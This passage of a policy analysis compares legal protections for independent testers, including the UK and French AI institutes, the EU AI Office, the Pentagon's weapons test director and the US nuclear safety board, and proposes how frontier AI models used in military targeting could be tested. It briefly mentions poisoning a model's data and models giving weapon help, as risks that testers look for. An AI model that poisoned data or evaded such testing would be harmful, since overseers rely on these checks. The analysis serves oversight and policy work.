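Supporters of a statute disagree about what powers it should give the institute. ControlAI, a campaign group, would make it an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends putting it at arm's length from ministers, but argues that regulatory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Developers may well say less to a tester that can fine them. Ministers give another reason for holding back, that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it, such as in hospitals or banks. This approach works for a faulty medical chatbot but much less well for a model that helps someone build a weapon, because that user does not answer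 to any sector's regulator.

The disagreement is mostly about power over companies, and Parliament could protect the institute from the British government without settling that question. A short law could fix the director's term, require publication on a set date and oblige ministers to answer serious findings in writing. The institute would not lose developers' goodwill over any of this. Whether to add a legal right of access is harder to decide. Such a right would help if a company refused to cooperate over a model sold in Britain, but the September episode suggests that the larger risk lies in Washington.

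### France's shared institute

France put its testers closer to the national security apparatus from the start. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), created in January 2025, is a network with no legal existence of its own. It links four public bodies: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyzes digital platforms. The General Secretariat for Defense and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers the network jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business.

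The secretariat is less military than it sounds. It coordinates security policy across the government, while the armed forces ministry buys weapons through its own procurement directorate and has a separate agency for military AI. ANSSI, which is part of the secretariat, does only defensive work, and other services carry out attacks. France therefore avoids the conflict within the NSA and GCHQ, which do both.

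The arrangement gives French testers a route to secret information and to the prime minister. It also draws on organizations that existed long before INESIA, so their expertise would survive if the network closed. But there is no single legal body whose independence a statute could protect, and a member of parliament who suspected interference might struggle to find out which partner was responsible. Both steering offices also have other priorities. The secretariat oversees the rules on official secrets, which could make it cautious about publishing, and the business directorate has a reason to help French developers such as Mistral. Neither office buys AI for the military, but nobody in the structure is mainly responsible for protecting the testers' independence.

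### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that Britain's institute lacks. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate its models, including through access to their source code. It can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts, and it can restrict a model or order it off the European market. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

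These powers may reduce Europeans' access to AI models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so EU rules can't explain most of the delay, though they may explain some of the difference between the EU and Britain.

The AI Office also has fewer ways to get classified information. The EU has no signals intelligence agency of its own, so the Office needs help from national governments for any test that depends on such information. Its legal power over companies does not make it independent of the Commission, which it answers to and which also wants a stronger European AI industry.

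Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a company sells a frontier model to the public and an army also buys it, the public version therefore stays under the Act. The Act does not cover a targeting system that the army builds on the same model, and it probably does not cover an edition made only for defense.

The exclusion reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and the law might not have passed without it. It helps the AI Office by giving defense ministries less reason to fight over its tests, because a bad result does not stop them from using a model for purely military work. But it also lets a European army install a model that the AI Office has ordered off the market. The Act doesn't require the army to explain the decision or read the evaluation. Any independent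 check has to come from the army's own country.

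## The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

The United States has had a legally protected check on military purchases since 1983, though it covers weapons and not AI models as such. The check is the Pentagon's test director, who works inside the department that buys the weapons, under a statute that touches on nearly all of the seven protections. The AI testers in Washington, London and Paris have no comparable statute. Despite the statute, the Defense Secretary cut most of the director's civilian staff in May 2025, and in July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its reports from its website.

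### Why Congress created the office

Before 1983 the armed services largely judged their own weapons. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* traces the office to the M16 rifle, which troops carried in Vietnam even though testing had left known problems with jamming and ammunition unresolved. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite a second scandal, the Sergeant York gun, in a 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office.

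The Sergeant York was an Army anti-aircraft weapon, with two 40-millimeter guns and a radar on a tank chassis. It was supposed to protect armored columns from helicopters and low-flying jets. The Army ordered it into production in 1982, although its radar still had trouble picking out aircraft against the ground. At one demonstration the guns reportedly swung toward the stand where the guests sat. The gun's testers served in the Army, which wanted the weapon and had no other new one ready for the job.

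The gun also became one of the new office's first big cases. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it after realistic trials in 1985, when the government had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. He concluded that it did not improve enough on existing weapons to justify the cost. The test director had no power to cancel weapons, but could give the Secretary a judgment from someone whose career did not depend on the gun.

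### The law, clause by clause

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code creates the director's post, and section 4171 connects the director's findings to decisions about buying. Both concern operational testing, which means trying a weapon in the field, under realistic combat conditions and with typical military users, to establish whether it is effective (it does its job) and suitable (ordinary troops can keep it working). Others are responsible for earlier tests, in which engineers check a design against its specifications. The director may only advise on those tests, and so doesn't grade a design that the office helped to shape.

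The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The director has no fixed term, and the President can dismiss the director for any reason but must tell both houses of Congress why. This requirement offers little protection, but if it had applied to CAISI, the White House would have had to explain to Congress why it removed Collin Burns after four days.

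Until 1993, the law required the director to report "directly, without intervening review or approval, to the Secretary of Defense personally". Congress deleted that requirement, and a year later it gave the director the right to communicate views to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary without anyone else's approval. This right is weaker than a direct reporting line because the Secretary can ignore the director's views. The same clause makes the director and staff independent of every official responsible for acquisition. The head of the Pentagon's AI office lacks this independence because the office answers to the under secretary who negotiates with AI companies.

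The director may see any Defense Department record he or she considers necessary, so a program manager can't lawfully withhold a document as irrelevant. The director may also send observers to any operational test, and the services must promptly give the director their results.

The services' own test units, not the director's staff, usually run the trials, but section 4171 of the U.S. Code forbids them to start testing a major program until the director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The director also decides how many copies of a major new system the department must buy for testing. These powers make it harder for a service to design a trial that its weapon is sure to pass, but some conflict of interest remains. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that military testers "ultimately answer to the service". The money for a trial also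 comes from the budget of the weapon under test, which gives the weapon's managers a reason to keep the trial small.

Employees of the company that makes a weapon may not take part in its operational test, unless the Secretary plans for them to help run or maintain it in combat. The director may not hire advisers who worked on the same system without a written waiver, which the department's inspector general reviews. A contractor that helped develop a system also may not help set the criteria for judging it.

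The department first buys a new weapon in small numbers, a stage called low-rate initial production, to supply copies for testing and get the factory working. Under the most powerful clause, it cannot decide to take a major program further until the director has reported on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress's defense committees must receive the report exactly as the Secretary received it, though the Secretary may attach comments.

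The director has no veto, however. The department could approve full production the day after receiving a damning report, and the Secretary wouldn't have to explain why. The duty to respond is the only one of the seven protections that the law hardly provides. The department can also get around the timing rule under a clause that Congress added in 2006, which lets it put a weapon into use before the production decision. In that case, the director reports "as soon as practicable" afterward.

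The director must send an annual report to the Secretary and Congress at the same time, by January 31. It must cover any waivers of testing requirements. The services may comment, but if they are late, the director can submit the report without their comments. If the report is classified or restricted, Congress must also get a version that needs no special handling.

### When the findings mattered and when they didn't

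The Army's IVAS goggles are an example of the system working. Microsoft built the headset, which lays maps and other information over a soldier's view. In trials in 2022, soldiers suffered headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and the test director's office reported that these impairments affected their missions. The Army had asked for about $400 million to buy up to 6,900 more sets. Congress refused most of the money and allowed $40 million to develop a better version. The Army knew about the problems from its own soldiers, but lawmakers had an assessment that did not come from the office asking for the money.

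The F-35 fighter is a less successful case. Its operational trials ended in 2023, years behind schedule, partly because a simulator that the testers needed was not ready. The department approved full production in March 2024, soon after it got the test director's report, even though the aircraft still fell short on reliability and availability. The department had followed the rule, but Lockheed Martin had already delivered roughly 1,000 of the aircraft under "low-rate" production, so there was little left to decide.

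Independent testing takes time and money, and the services have long complained about both. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments have found no undue delay or expense from it. The F-35 program suggests that the services have adapted to slow testing by buying weapons while it continues.

### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that the law did not require. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) left it 30 civilian positions. Everyone else was to get a dismissal notice within seven days, and the office's senior executives went on leave at once. Hegseth also told the under secretary for acquisition, one of the officials from whom the test director is legally independent, to have the office's contractor support ended.

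Hegseth said that the changes would save more than $300 million a year and get the best systems to troops faster. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* puts the department's annual spending on weapons and equipment at $315 billion, so the claimed saving is about a tenth of one percent of the spending that the office exists to check. Hegseth acknowledged the wider trade in a November speech quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A Secretary may reasonably believe that old equipment endangers troops more than undertested equipment does, but the department needs testers to find out whether that is true of a particular weapon.

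The law on removal did not help, because the office had no Senate-confirmed director to remove. Amy Henninger, the current director, did not have a confirmation hearing until July.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30. Staff counts differ, even among those drawn from this audit. The appendix lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Warren and Norcross cite the same audit for a fall from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also gives 126, and adds that 106 of those positions were filled.

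The figure for the whole office is almost certainly 126. The appendix sorts the May positions into areas that include one the office created only after the order, and Military Times reports that the office closed two directorates. The missing 37 positions were probably in units that the appendix leaves out. Early news reports put the cut at just over half because they started from a lower number. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* lists 94 people, 12 of them military. All the accounts give 30 civilian positions after the order, a cut of about three-quarters from 126. Even after recovering to 45, the office has little more than a third of what it had.

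By GAO's count, the number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years at 237 or more. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counts 251 and 152. POGO uses the office's published lists, which may omit classified programs that GAO includes. Both counts fell by more than 90. Some programs had finished testing, some had been canceled or merged with others, and some no longer needed oversight in the office's view, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the lack of staff. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* connects the shorter list to doubts about the Army's new rifle. Congress created the office partly because of an earlier Army rifle, the M16.

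The remaining staff told GAO's auditors that they were assigned too many programs, or programs in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. One of the closed directorates had handled emerging technologies. The office also lost its senior executive deputies, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's. Lower-ranking staff took over their duties and have less standing in disputes with the officers who run weapons programs.

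The office also had trouble accessing the department's raw test data for about two months after contract work stopped at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research organization that manages the data. The Federation of American Scientists lists a center at the same institute among its candidates to check the NSA's AI benchmark. Since a Defense Secretary can end the institute's support for one tester within a week, he or she could presumably end its support for the NSA's benchmark too.

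GAO also found that the office had less space for secure work, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. Together, these changes create a risk that faults will go undetected, but the auditors have not so far confirmed that any weapon reached troops with a problem the office missed because of the cuts. Such a case might take years to appear, and a smaller office is less likely to find it.

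### Congress's answer

Congress responded with Section 904 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the duties in the law. The director may hire help from federally funded research centers, and the Secretary must also provide enough funding for that help. The section also gives the director access to the services' approved test plans so that the director can review them independently.

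None of these requirements specifies a number, and the Secretary can argue about what "sufficient" means. Responsible Statecraft reports that, after section 904 became law, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. Warren and Norcross argue that the department is violating the new requirements. Congress also asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, due within 60 days after a spending law passed. Military Times found that the department still hadn't delivered it by May 2026.

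The same defense act also weakened the office in a less obvious way. Section 1801 added a new duty, which appears first on the director's list in the current text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The director must now ensure that operational testing supports "the objectives of the defense acquisition system". This could be harmless, since those objectives should include weapons that work. But an impatient official could also quote it when a trial threatens a schedule. Congress rejected a similar idea in its work on the fiscal 2015 act, when a draft would have told the office not to impede schedules unnecessarily or add to costs.

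The statute limited some of the damage. Hegseth's order was aimed at "non-statutory" functions, so it left the duties written into law in place. Congress could assess the smaller office against those duties, and it told GAO to do so. CAISI has no such list of duties in law. Even so, the director's independence from acquisition officials gave little protection against the Secretary, who oversees both and controls the staff.

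### The missing reports

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to its annual reports from 2000 onward and moved the collection to a secure network. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. Henninger gave the order, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story.

The department justified hiding the reports by saying that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered, unclassified facts from them into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This concern has some merit. One sentence about a radar's software and another about a missile's spare parts may each be harmless, but a model that can read thousands of pages in minutes will find combinations that human analysts would have missed. But it is a much weaker reason for hiding 25 years of old reports, because any foreign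 intelligence service that wanted them has had time to save copies. POGO found that anyone with the address could still open many of the files on August 17, and it has put up its own archive.

The removal may also be illegal. Section 139 requires an unrestricted version of the annual report for Congress but does not mention the public. POGO points to another statute, which requires the department to post the reports it must send Congress on a public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that Warren and Norcross had asked for an explanation by August 26. A defense official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would be public. The next report is due by January 31, 2027.

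Officials have cited security reasons for restricting these reports before. The office took them off its website after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Tom Christie, then its director, later described the thinking to the Center for Public Integrity as "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Under President Biden, the office moved many performance details into a restricted version for officials and lawmakers, as Breaking Defense reported at the time. Warren objected then too, and in December 2022 Congress tightened the wording to require an unrestricted version of any restricted report. The amendment did not guarantee that anyone outside Congress would see the unrestricted version.

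The Pentagon's AI office has drawn similar complaints. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that experts wanted the office to share more with the public, as it did before it was renamed and its website redesigned.

### Would an AI model count as a major program?

Price seems to be the first obstacle to using this law for AI. Most of the test director's strongest powers apply to major defense acquisition programs. Under the department's 2020 rules, a program counted as major if it would cost more than about $525 million in research or about $3.1 billion in purchases, in 2020 dollars. A frontier AI contract worth up to $200 million is well below both thresholds. The four 2025 contracts together could reach $800 million, which would pass the research threshold only if the department treated them as one research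 program.

Cost is a poor guide to an AI model's importance. An important fighter is expensive because most of the money goes to building aircraft. An AI developer, by contrast, pays for training itself, sells the model to millions of customers, and can charge the armed forces a small fraction of the training cost. Project Maven may rely on a model for thousands of targets under a contract that costs less than a few fighters.

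A little-noticed provision of the law also lets the director designate a program as major, whatever it costs. The director could therefore probably designate the use of Grok in Maven and require a test plan and a report to Congress without new legislation. It is unclear whether a director would do so. At the July 2025 hearing, Warren asked Henninger whether the office would keep honoring requests from Congress to add programs to its list. Henninger promised to review all suggestions but did not commit to accepting them. The office, which has 45 civilian positions and no directorate for emerging technologies, would also need to find people who know how to test a language model.

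The department's newer, faster routes for buying technology widen the gap. One route, the middle tier of acquisition, skips many of the usual steps and falls outside the office's explicit mandate. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch such programs more closely, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110. Staff worried that the services might choose this route to avoid testing. A law for AI models would have to cover them by what they do, or the department could buy them through a route the law didn't name.

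### What replaces the production decision?

Section 4171 depends on a stage, low-rate production, that even a designated model would never go through. A vendor can switch a chatbot on for 50 people or three million on the same afternoon, and the model people use in June may not be the one they used in May.

The closest provision in existing law is the clause on weapons that enter use early. A decision to put a model into operational use would seem to trigger it, and the director would then have to report to Congress as soon as practicable. That would be better than nothing, but it has the weakness that the F-35 case exposed, because officers would already depend on the model by the time the report arrived.

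A better substitute would be the model's first use for a new kind of mission, because success at drafting memos is little evidence that a model can choose targets well. The department could let a few hundred people try a model on a new job, under the tester's observation, and expand its use only after Congress had received the report. This trial would serve the same purpose as low-rate production, provided that the law capped the number of users. Without a cap, the department could extend the trial to the whole force before Congress received the report.

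Contract renewals would be easier to police because payments are recorded and an official has to sign. But a renewal might come once a year, long after the important choices, so it would work better as a backstop.

Monthly updates need something quicker than a field trial. Suppose that a model makes a serious mistake in 2% of targeting questions, and the tester wants to know whether an update has pushed that to 4%. Suppose also that the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real doubling. The standard formula gives the number of questions needed for each version:

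(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 900

If an officer needs five minutes to grade an answer, 900 answers take 75 hours, or about a week's work for two people. That workload is manageable every month and fits within the 30 days in which the department wants new models in use. Detecting changes in rarer mistakes, which may be the ones that kill people, takes far more questions. Under the same conditions, detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% takes about 9,200.

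Such a check would not meet the legal definition of an operational test, at least under the rule that ties production to completed trials, because that rule excludes assessments based only on computer modeling or simulation. The exclusion makes sense for AI too, since a model may answer test questions well and still mislead a tired officer. The quick check should therefore be used to decide whether to repeat the full trial. An update that passed could be released immediately. If an update failed, users would keep the old version until the tester had watched people work with the new one.

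That requires the right to keep the old version. This seems feasible for Claude on the department's own systems, since the California court found that Anthropic cannot change a model after the department has installed it. A model the vendor runs on its own servers is harder to keep unchanged, and the buyer would have to negotiate for that right.

In December 2025 GAO had already recommended that the department's policies for weapons in general bring testers in early and have them test repeatedly as a system develops. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the department had not yet carried out any of them.

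### Other parts that need changing

The access clause would need the most revision. It covers records and data "in the Department of Defense", which is enough when the department owns the prototype and much of the engineering data. But an AI developer keeps its training data, and usually the model's weights, on its own premises. A test director for AI would need a right to see those too, or contracts that secured that access before the purchase.

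The rules on contractors fit AI better, with one exception. They would keep a developer from writing the test for its own model. They might also require a waiver for a firm like Scale AI if it had already tested the same model for the developer. But the law lets a maker's employees join a test if they will support the system in combat. A developer that sells a service supports it continuously, so this exception could leave the rule with little effect.

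Secrecy seems more manageable than the dispute over the annual reports suggests. Publishing a detailed account of how to poison Grok's data would be dangerous, but the director's two main findings state only whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable. A public summary could give both findings for each model and version, with the date of the test, and leave the reasons in a classified annex.

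The design would do little to reduce the danger to people other than the weapon's users. The law requires a test of whether a weapon works for its users, so a director might well find, correctly, that the model in the guided weapon example is effective and suitable. A test director could judge Grok in a targeting system, but a tester like CAISI would still have to assess what the same model might do for a terrorist.

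No published proposal seems to call for an AI test director with these protections inside the Defense Department. The closest legal equivalent is the section 1533 model assessment team, led by the head of the AI office. Congress could involve the existing test director without creating a new office by giving the director a seat on that team and the right to send its findings to the defense committees unedited. The director would need staff for the extra work, and the director's recent experience suggests that Congress would have to set the number of positions in law.

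## The board that reviews US nuclear weapons plants

Congress has gone further in separating nuclear safety oversight than it did with the Pentagon's test director, who works inside the department that does the buying. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and the rest of the work went to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department. According to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025), three members of Congress said the split was meant to end a conflict of interest and make the public more confident in the industry's safety. In their letter, the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) complained that the Energy Department now seemed to be encroaching on the regulator's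 licensing work.

The 1974 law did not give the new regulator general authority over nuclear weapons plants. The Energy Department and its predecessors both ran the plants and judged their safety. During the Cold War, the government shielded the plants from independent oversight to maximize production, and workers, neighbors and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). In the 1980s, press reports of contaminated air, soil and water led Congress to investigate, according to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*.

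In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to review the plants from outside the Energy Department. In a department presentation, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, Sosson (2026) attributes the decision to growing concerns about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The department still operates and regulates the plants, but it has to answer the board's recommendations in public.

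### How the board works

The board is an independent body in the executive branch. The President appoints its five members from civilian life with the Senate's consent, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DNFSB Board*. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

The board also employs its own experts. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), it had about 90 staff in fiscal 2019, roughly 65 in the technical office, to cover more than 150 facilities at ten sites. Ten resident inspectors worked at five sites and sent the board weekly reports. Reviewers can evidently learn nuclear secrets without working for the department that keeps them, which weakens the argument that only a buyer's own people know enough to test what it buys.

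By law, the Energy Secretary must give the board access to whatever facilities, people and information "the Board considers necessary", so the board decides what access it needs.

Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the board sends the Secretary a draft of any formal recommendation and allows 30 days for comments. It then sends the final version and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer there. The board can extend this deadline by up to 45 days.

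If the Secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to six congressional committees. If the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to write a plan and a year to carry it out, and must explain any delay to Congress. Even without extensions, the process can take about 17 months.

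The board can't order a shutdown, write safety rules or fine anyone. It can require the Secretary to report on a subject, and such a requirement is binding.

The military customer has little part in this procedure. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public safety, the President decides what to do, and the Defense Secretary receives the recommendation only "for information purposes". Military demand can still affect the outcome, because an Energy Secretary who finds that a safety measure would interfere with meeting the year's weapons stockpile requirements can report this to the President and Congress instead of carrying out the plan.

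### A recommendation about tritium

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, increases the power of nuclear warheads. Half of any supply decays in about 12 years, so warheads need regular refills, which come from the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In 2019 the board made a formal recommendation on the safety of the site's tritium facilities. It was concerned that people working nearby could receive large doses of radiation if, for example, an earthquake started a fire.

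The Energy Department rejected the recommendation. In October 2023 the board used its other power and required the department to report every year on its progress in upgrading safety systems and completing the related analysis. The department evidently had improvements under way, so it seems to have shared at least some of the board's concern. The board could now check the work every year, but it did not get the plan and one-year deadline that would have followed if the department had accepted the recommendation. The next report was due on April 4, 2026, and in July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the report had not arrived.

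The department has rarely rejected a recommendation, and according to an older AllGov account, it had never formally rejected one. Having to give reasons in public may discourage a Secretary from refusing, but the board may also avoid proposing what the department would refuse, and a Secretary can accept a recommendation and then neglect the work.

The last of these seems to have happened with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020), which concerned the department's nuclear safety requirements. The department wrote an implementation plan, which the law requires only when the Secretary accepts a recommendation. Six years later, some of the promised work was overdue, and the board had received no explanation.

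### The fight over access

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order on how its staff should deal with the board. The order left out the words "as the Board considers necessary", so the department would decide what the board needed to see. It also allowed officials to withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and exempted facilities in the lower hazard categories.

The order defined the public as people outside the boundaries of a site, which excluded workers inside from the board's oversight. Since 1990, the department had accepted at least seven board recommendations on worker safety without objecting to the board's authority. In the same month as the order, officials began to exclude board staff from some safety deliberations at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. Board staff had attended such meetings since at least 1993.

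The department had a reason to want clearer boundaries. In 2017 the directors of its national laboratories complained that the department had let the board become the "de facto regulator" of all its operations, including work unrelated to national security. Officials also thought the old manual blurred the line between the department as owner and the board as adviser. If staff obey an adviser's every suggestion, the adviser has power without responsibility for the results. But the department could have limited the board's influence over unrelated work without restricting what it could learn about weapons plants. The Government Accountability Office found that several of the new provisions conflicted with the law as it stood in 2018, which the department disputed.

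Congress sided with the board in December 2019. It changed "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", applied this to facilities in every hazard category, and specified that the people whose safety the board should consider include employees and contractors. It also barred the board from publishing the department's confidential deliberations, which implies that the board may see them. Every six months, the board had to give Congress a list of any requests that the Secretary had refused. The department replaced its order in June 2020, and the two bodies signed a written agreement on access in 2022.

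These protections worked for a while. Summers (2025), then the board's acting chairman, reported no refusals in the first half of 2025. But on March 10, 2026, two senior department officials, one of them Sosson, sent field offices a memo that revived much of the old position. The officials told staff to withhold drafts of safety standards and refer doubtful requests to headquarters.

The memo stressed that the board is advisory and that the President and the Secretary need to deliberate in private. It also argued that the board may review only standards already in force, and that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's work. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied in an April letter that Congress had settled the matter of drafts in 2019. The board also pointed out that the sentence after the exclusion entitles it to any information on atomic weapons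 that it needs for its other work.

The board seems to have the better legal case. It can't give orders because its role is advisory, but that is no reason for it to advise without seeing the evidence. Confidentiality is a more serious concern, since officials may speak less freely in front of an outsider. Congress dealt with that by forbidding disclosure, so the board can review the discussions without making them public.

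By the end of June, the department had explicitly refused eight requests, and the board called its access problems the most significant in its history. The board could not complete a review of the electrical testers that workers at Pantex use on nuclear explosives. These testers could create a serious hazard by sending stray current into an explosive. The department had paused its help on March 11 while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction.

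The board also did not receive many draft safety rules. In August the department announced that it had revised 46 operating directives and canceled four others, which it described as a shift from procedural compliance to accountability for performance. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the department's acting inspector general to examine whether the changes had weakened safety and how much contractors had influenced them. The board can still criticize a rule after it takes effect, but the department then has to reverse a decision instead of correcting a draft.

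The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Neugeboren (2026) writes in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the material withheld at the department's Nevada site included unredacted reports and schedules of highly hazardous activities.

### One member out of five

The board needs three members for a quorum, and it had only two from January 2025. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reported that acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee. Lee has more than 30 years of experience in radiation protection and nuclear safety, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the defense act for fiscal 2020 stopped most members from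 serving past the end of their terms. The act, which also strengthened the board's access, therefore made vacancies more likely.

The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January if nobody filled its vacant seats. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) still described Lee as the only member in July. In November, the Arms Control Association criticized the White House for not nominating enough people.

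The staff can still inspect plants and report what they find. Before leaving, Summers gave senior officials the authority to set reporting requirements, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*. But the department has missed many reporting deadlines, including one for responding to an investigation at Pantex. Workers there had raised concerns about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe, and the board found 19 opportunities for improvement. Some department officials blamed missing responses on the board's lack of a quorum. Lee replied that the law requires the department to cooperate with or without a quorum.

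The department's public duty to answer is more vulnerable because it depends on the board first making a formal recommendation. A President can suspend the whole procedure by not nominating anyone to the board, without issuing an order or persuading Congress to change the law. There is no public evidence that the White House left the seats empty for this purpose, but the department avoids the duty either way.

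### What an AI tester could borrow

The right of access would be valuable to CAISI, which has to rely on cooperation. An AI law could let the tester decide which models, records and staff it needs to see. The law should expressly cover unreleased models and draft test results, since an agency could call either predecisional. If Congress excluded military operations from the tester's remit, the same clause would also need to guarantee the tester access to information about them.

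The six-monthly list of refusals would be easy to copy. It creates a dated record of disputes that would otherwise stay private, with the reason for each refusal. But Congress has had the nuclear board's list since July, and the board still lacked full access in November, so a right of access that depends on Congress to enforce it can fail for months.

The duty to answer would need a faster schedule for AI models. The nuclear board's process allows 30 days for comments and 45 for an answer, and those 75 days are far longer than the Defense Department's 30-day target for new models. An official could, for example, have to answer within two weeks and before using the model for a new kind of mission. The answers would be less thorough, but a brief explanation before officers rely on a model is more useful than a full one two months later.

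The nuclear law exempts classified information from publication and does not require a public version in its place. The same exemption would leave a larger gap in AI testing, because many findings about a targeting model would be classified. An AI law would therefore have to require an unclassified summary of both the finding and the response to it. The law should also let the tester's senior career official issue findings while appointed posts are vacant. This would give an unelected official more power, but only to demand an explanation.

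Other parts of the nuclear arrangement would be harder to copy. A plutonium building stays in one place for decades, so a resident inspector can get to know its equipment and staff. An AI model, by contrast, may run on many networks at once and change every month. A tester with permanent access to the records of the Pentagon's AI platform could do some of an inspector's work, but would miss copies running elsewhere.

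Nuclear safety is also a mature engineering discipline. One of the main dangers in handling plutonium is an accidental chain reaction, and engineers can calculate how close a process is to starting one. They use a number, k, for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. When k is 0.95, a single fission leads to this many in total:

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20

A nuclear chain reaction dies out when k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, is below 1. At k = 1 the reaction can sustain itself, so engineers set a limit below 1 and reviewers can check the calculation. AI testers have no comparable number for how close a model is to giving a stranger a usable weapon design. An official could therefore reject an AI finding by arguing that the test measured the wrong thing, and might be right. An official's duty to answer findings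 would work better if it required competing evidence as well as an objection.

The nuclear board also has the advantage of a single operator. The Energy Department controls all the plants, so one Secretary can accept a recommendation and order the repairs. By contrast, several companies build frontier AI models, and many agencies use them. If a tester found that someone could poison the data a model relies on, the developer might have to retrain the model while the Defense Department stopped using it for targeting. A law could make the official who approves a model's use accountable for deciding whether to stop using it, but the developer would need a separate obligation. Neither rule would apply to a private user who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

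## When a civilian standards agency relied on the NSA for cryptography

The nuclear safety board can argue with the Energy Department about plutonium because it employs dozens of its own experts. NIST, the civilian agency that now houses CAISI, was in a weaker position in the early 2000s, when the NSA asked it to approve Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers used in encryption. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) reports that NIST had only four cryptographers at the time. No one on its staff was an expert in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind the method. NIST approved it in 2006, and documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built in a secret way to defeat it.

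### How the constants could give away the keys

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a string of bits that nobody else should be able to guess. Computers can't gather randomness from physical events quickly enough to make all the keys they need, so they use a generator that stretches a short random number into a long string that looks random. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys, however strong the encryption is.

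An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Adding s copies of a point Q gives another point, written sQ. A computer can calculate sQ almost instantly, but on a well-chosen curve it has no practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

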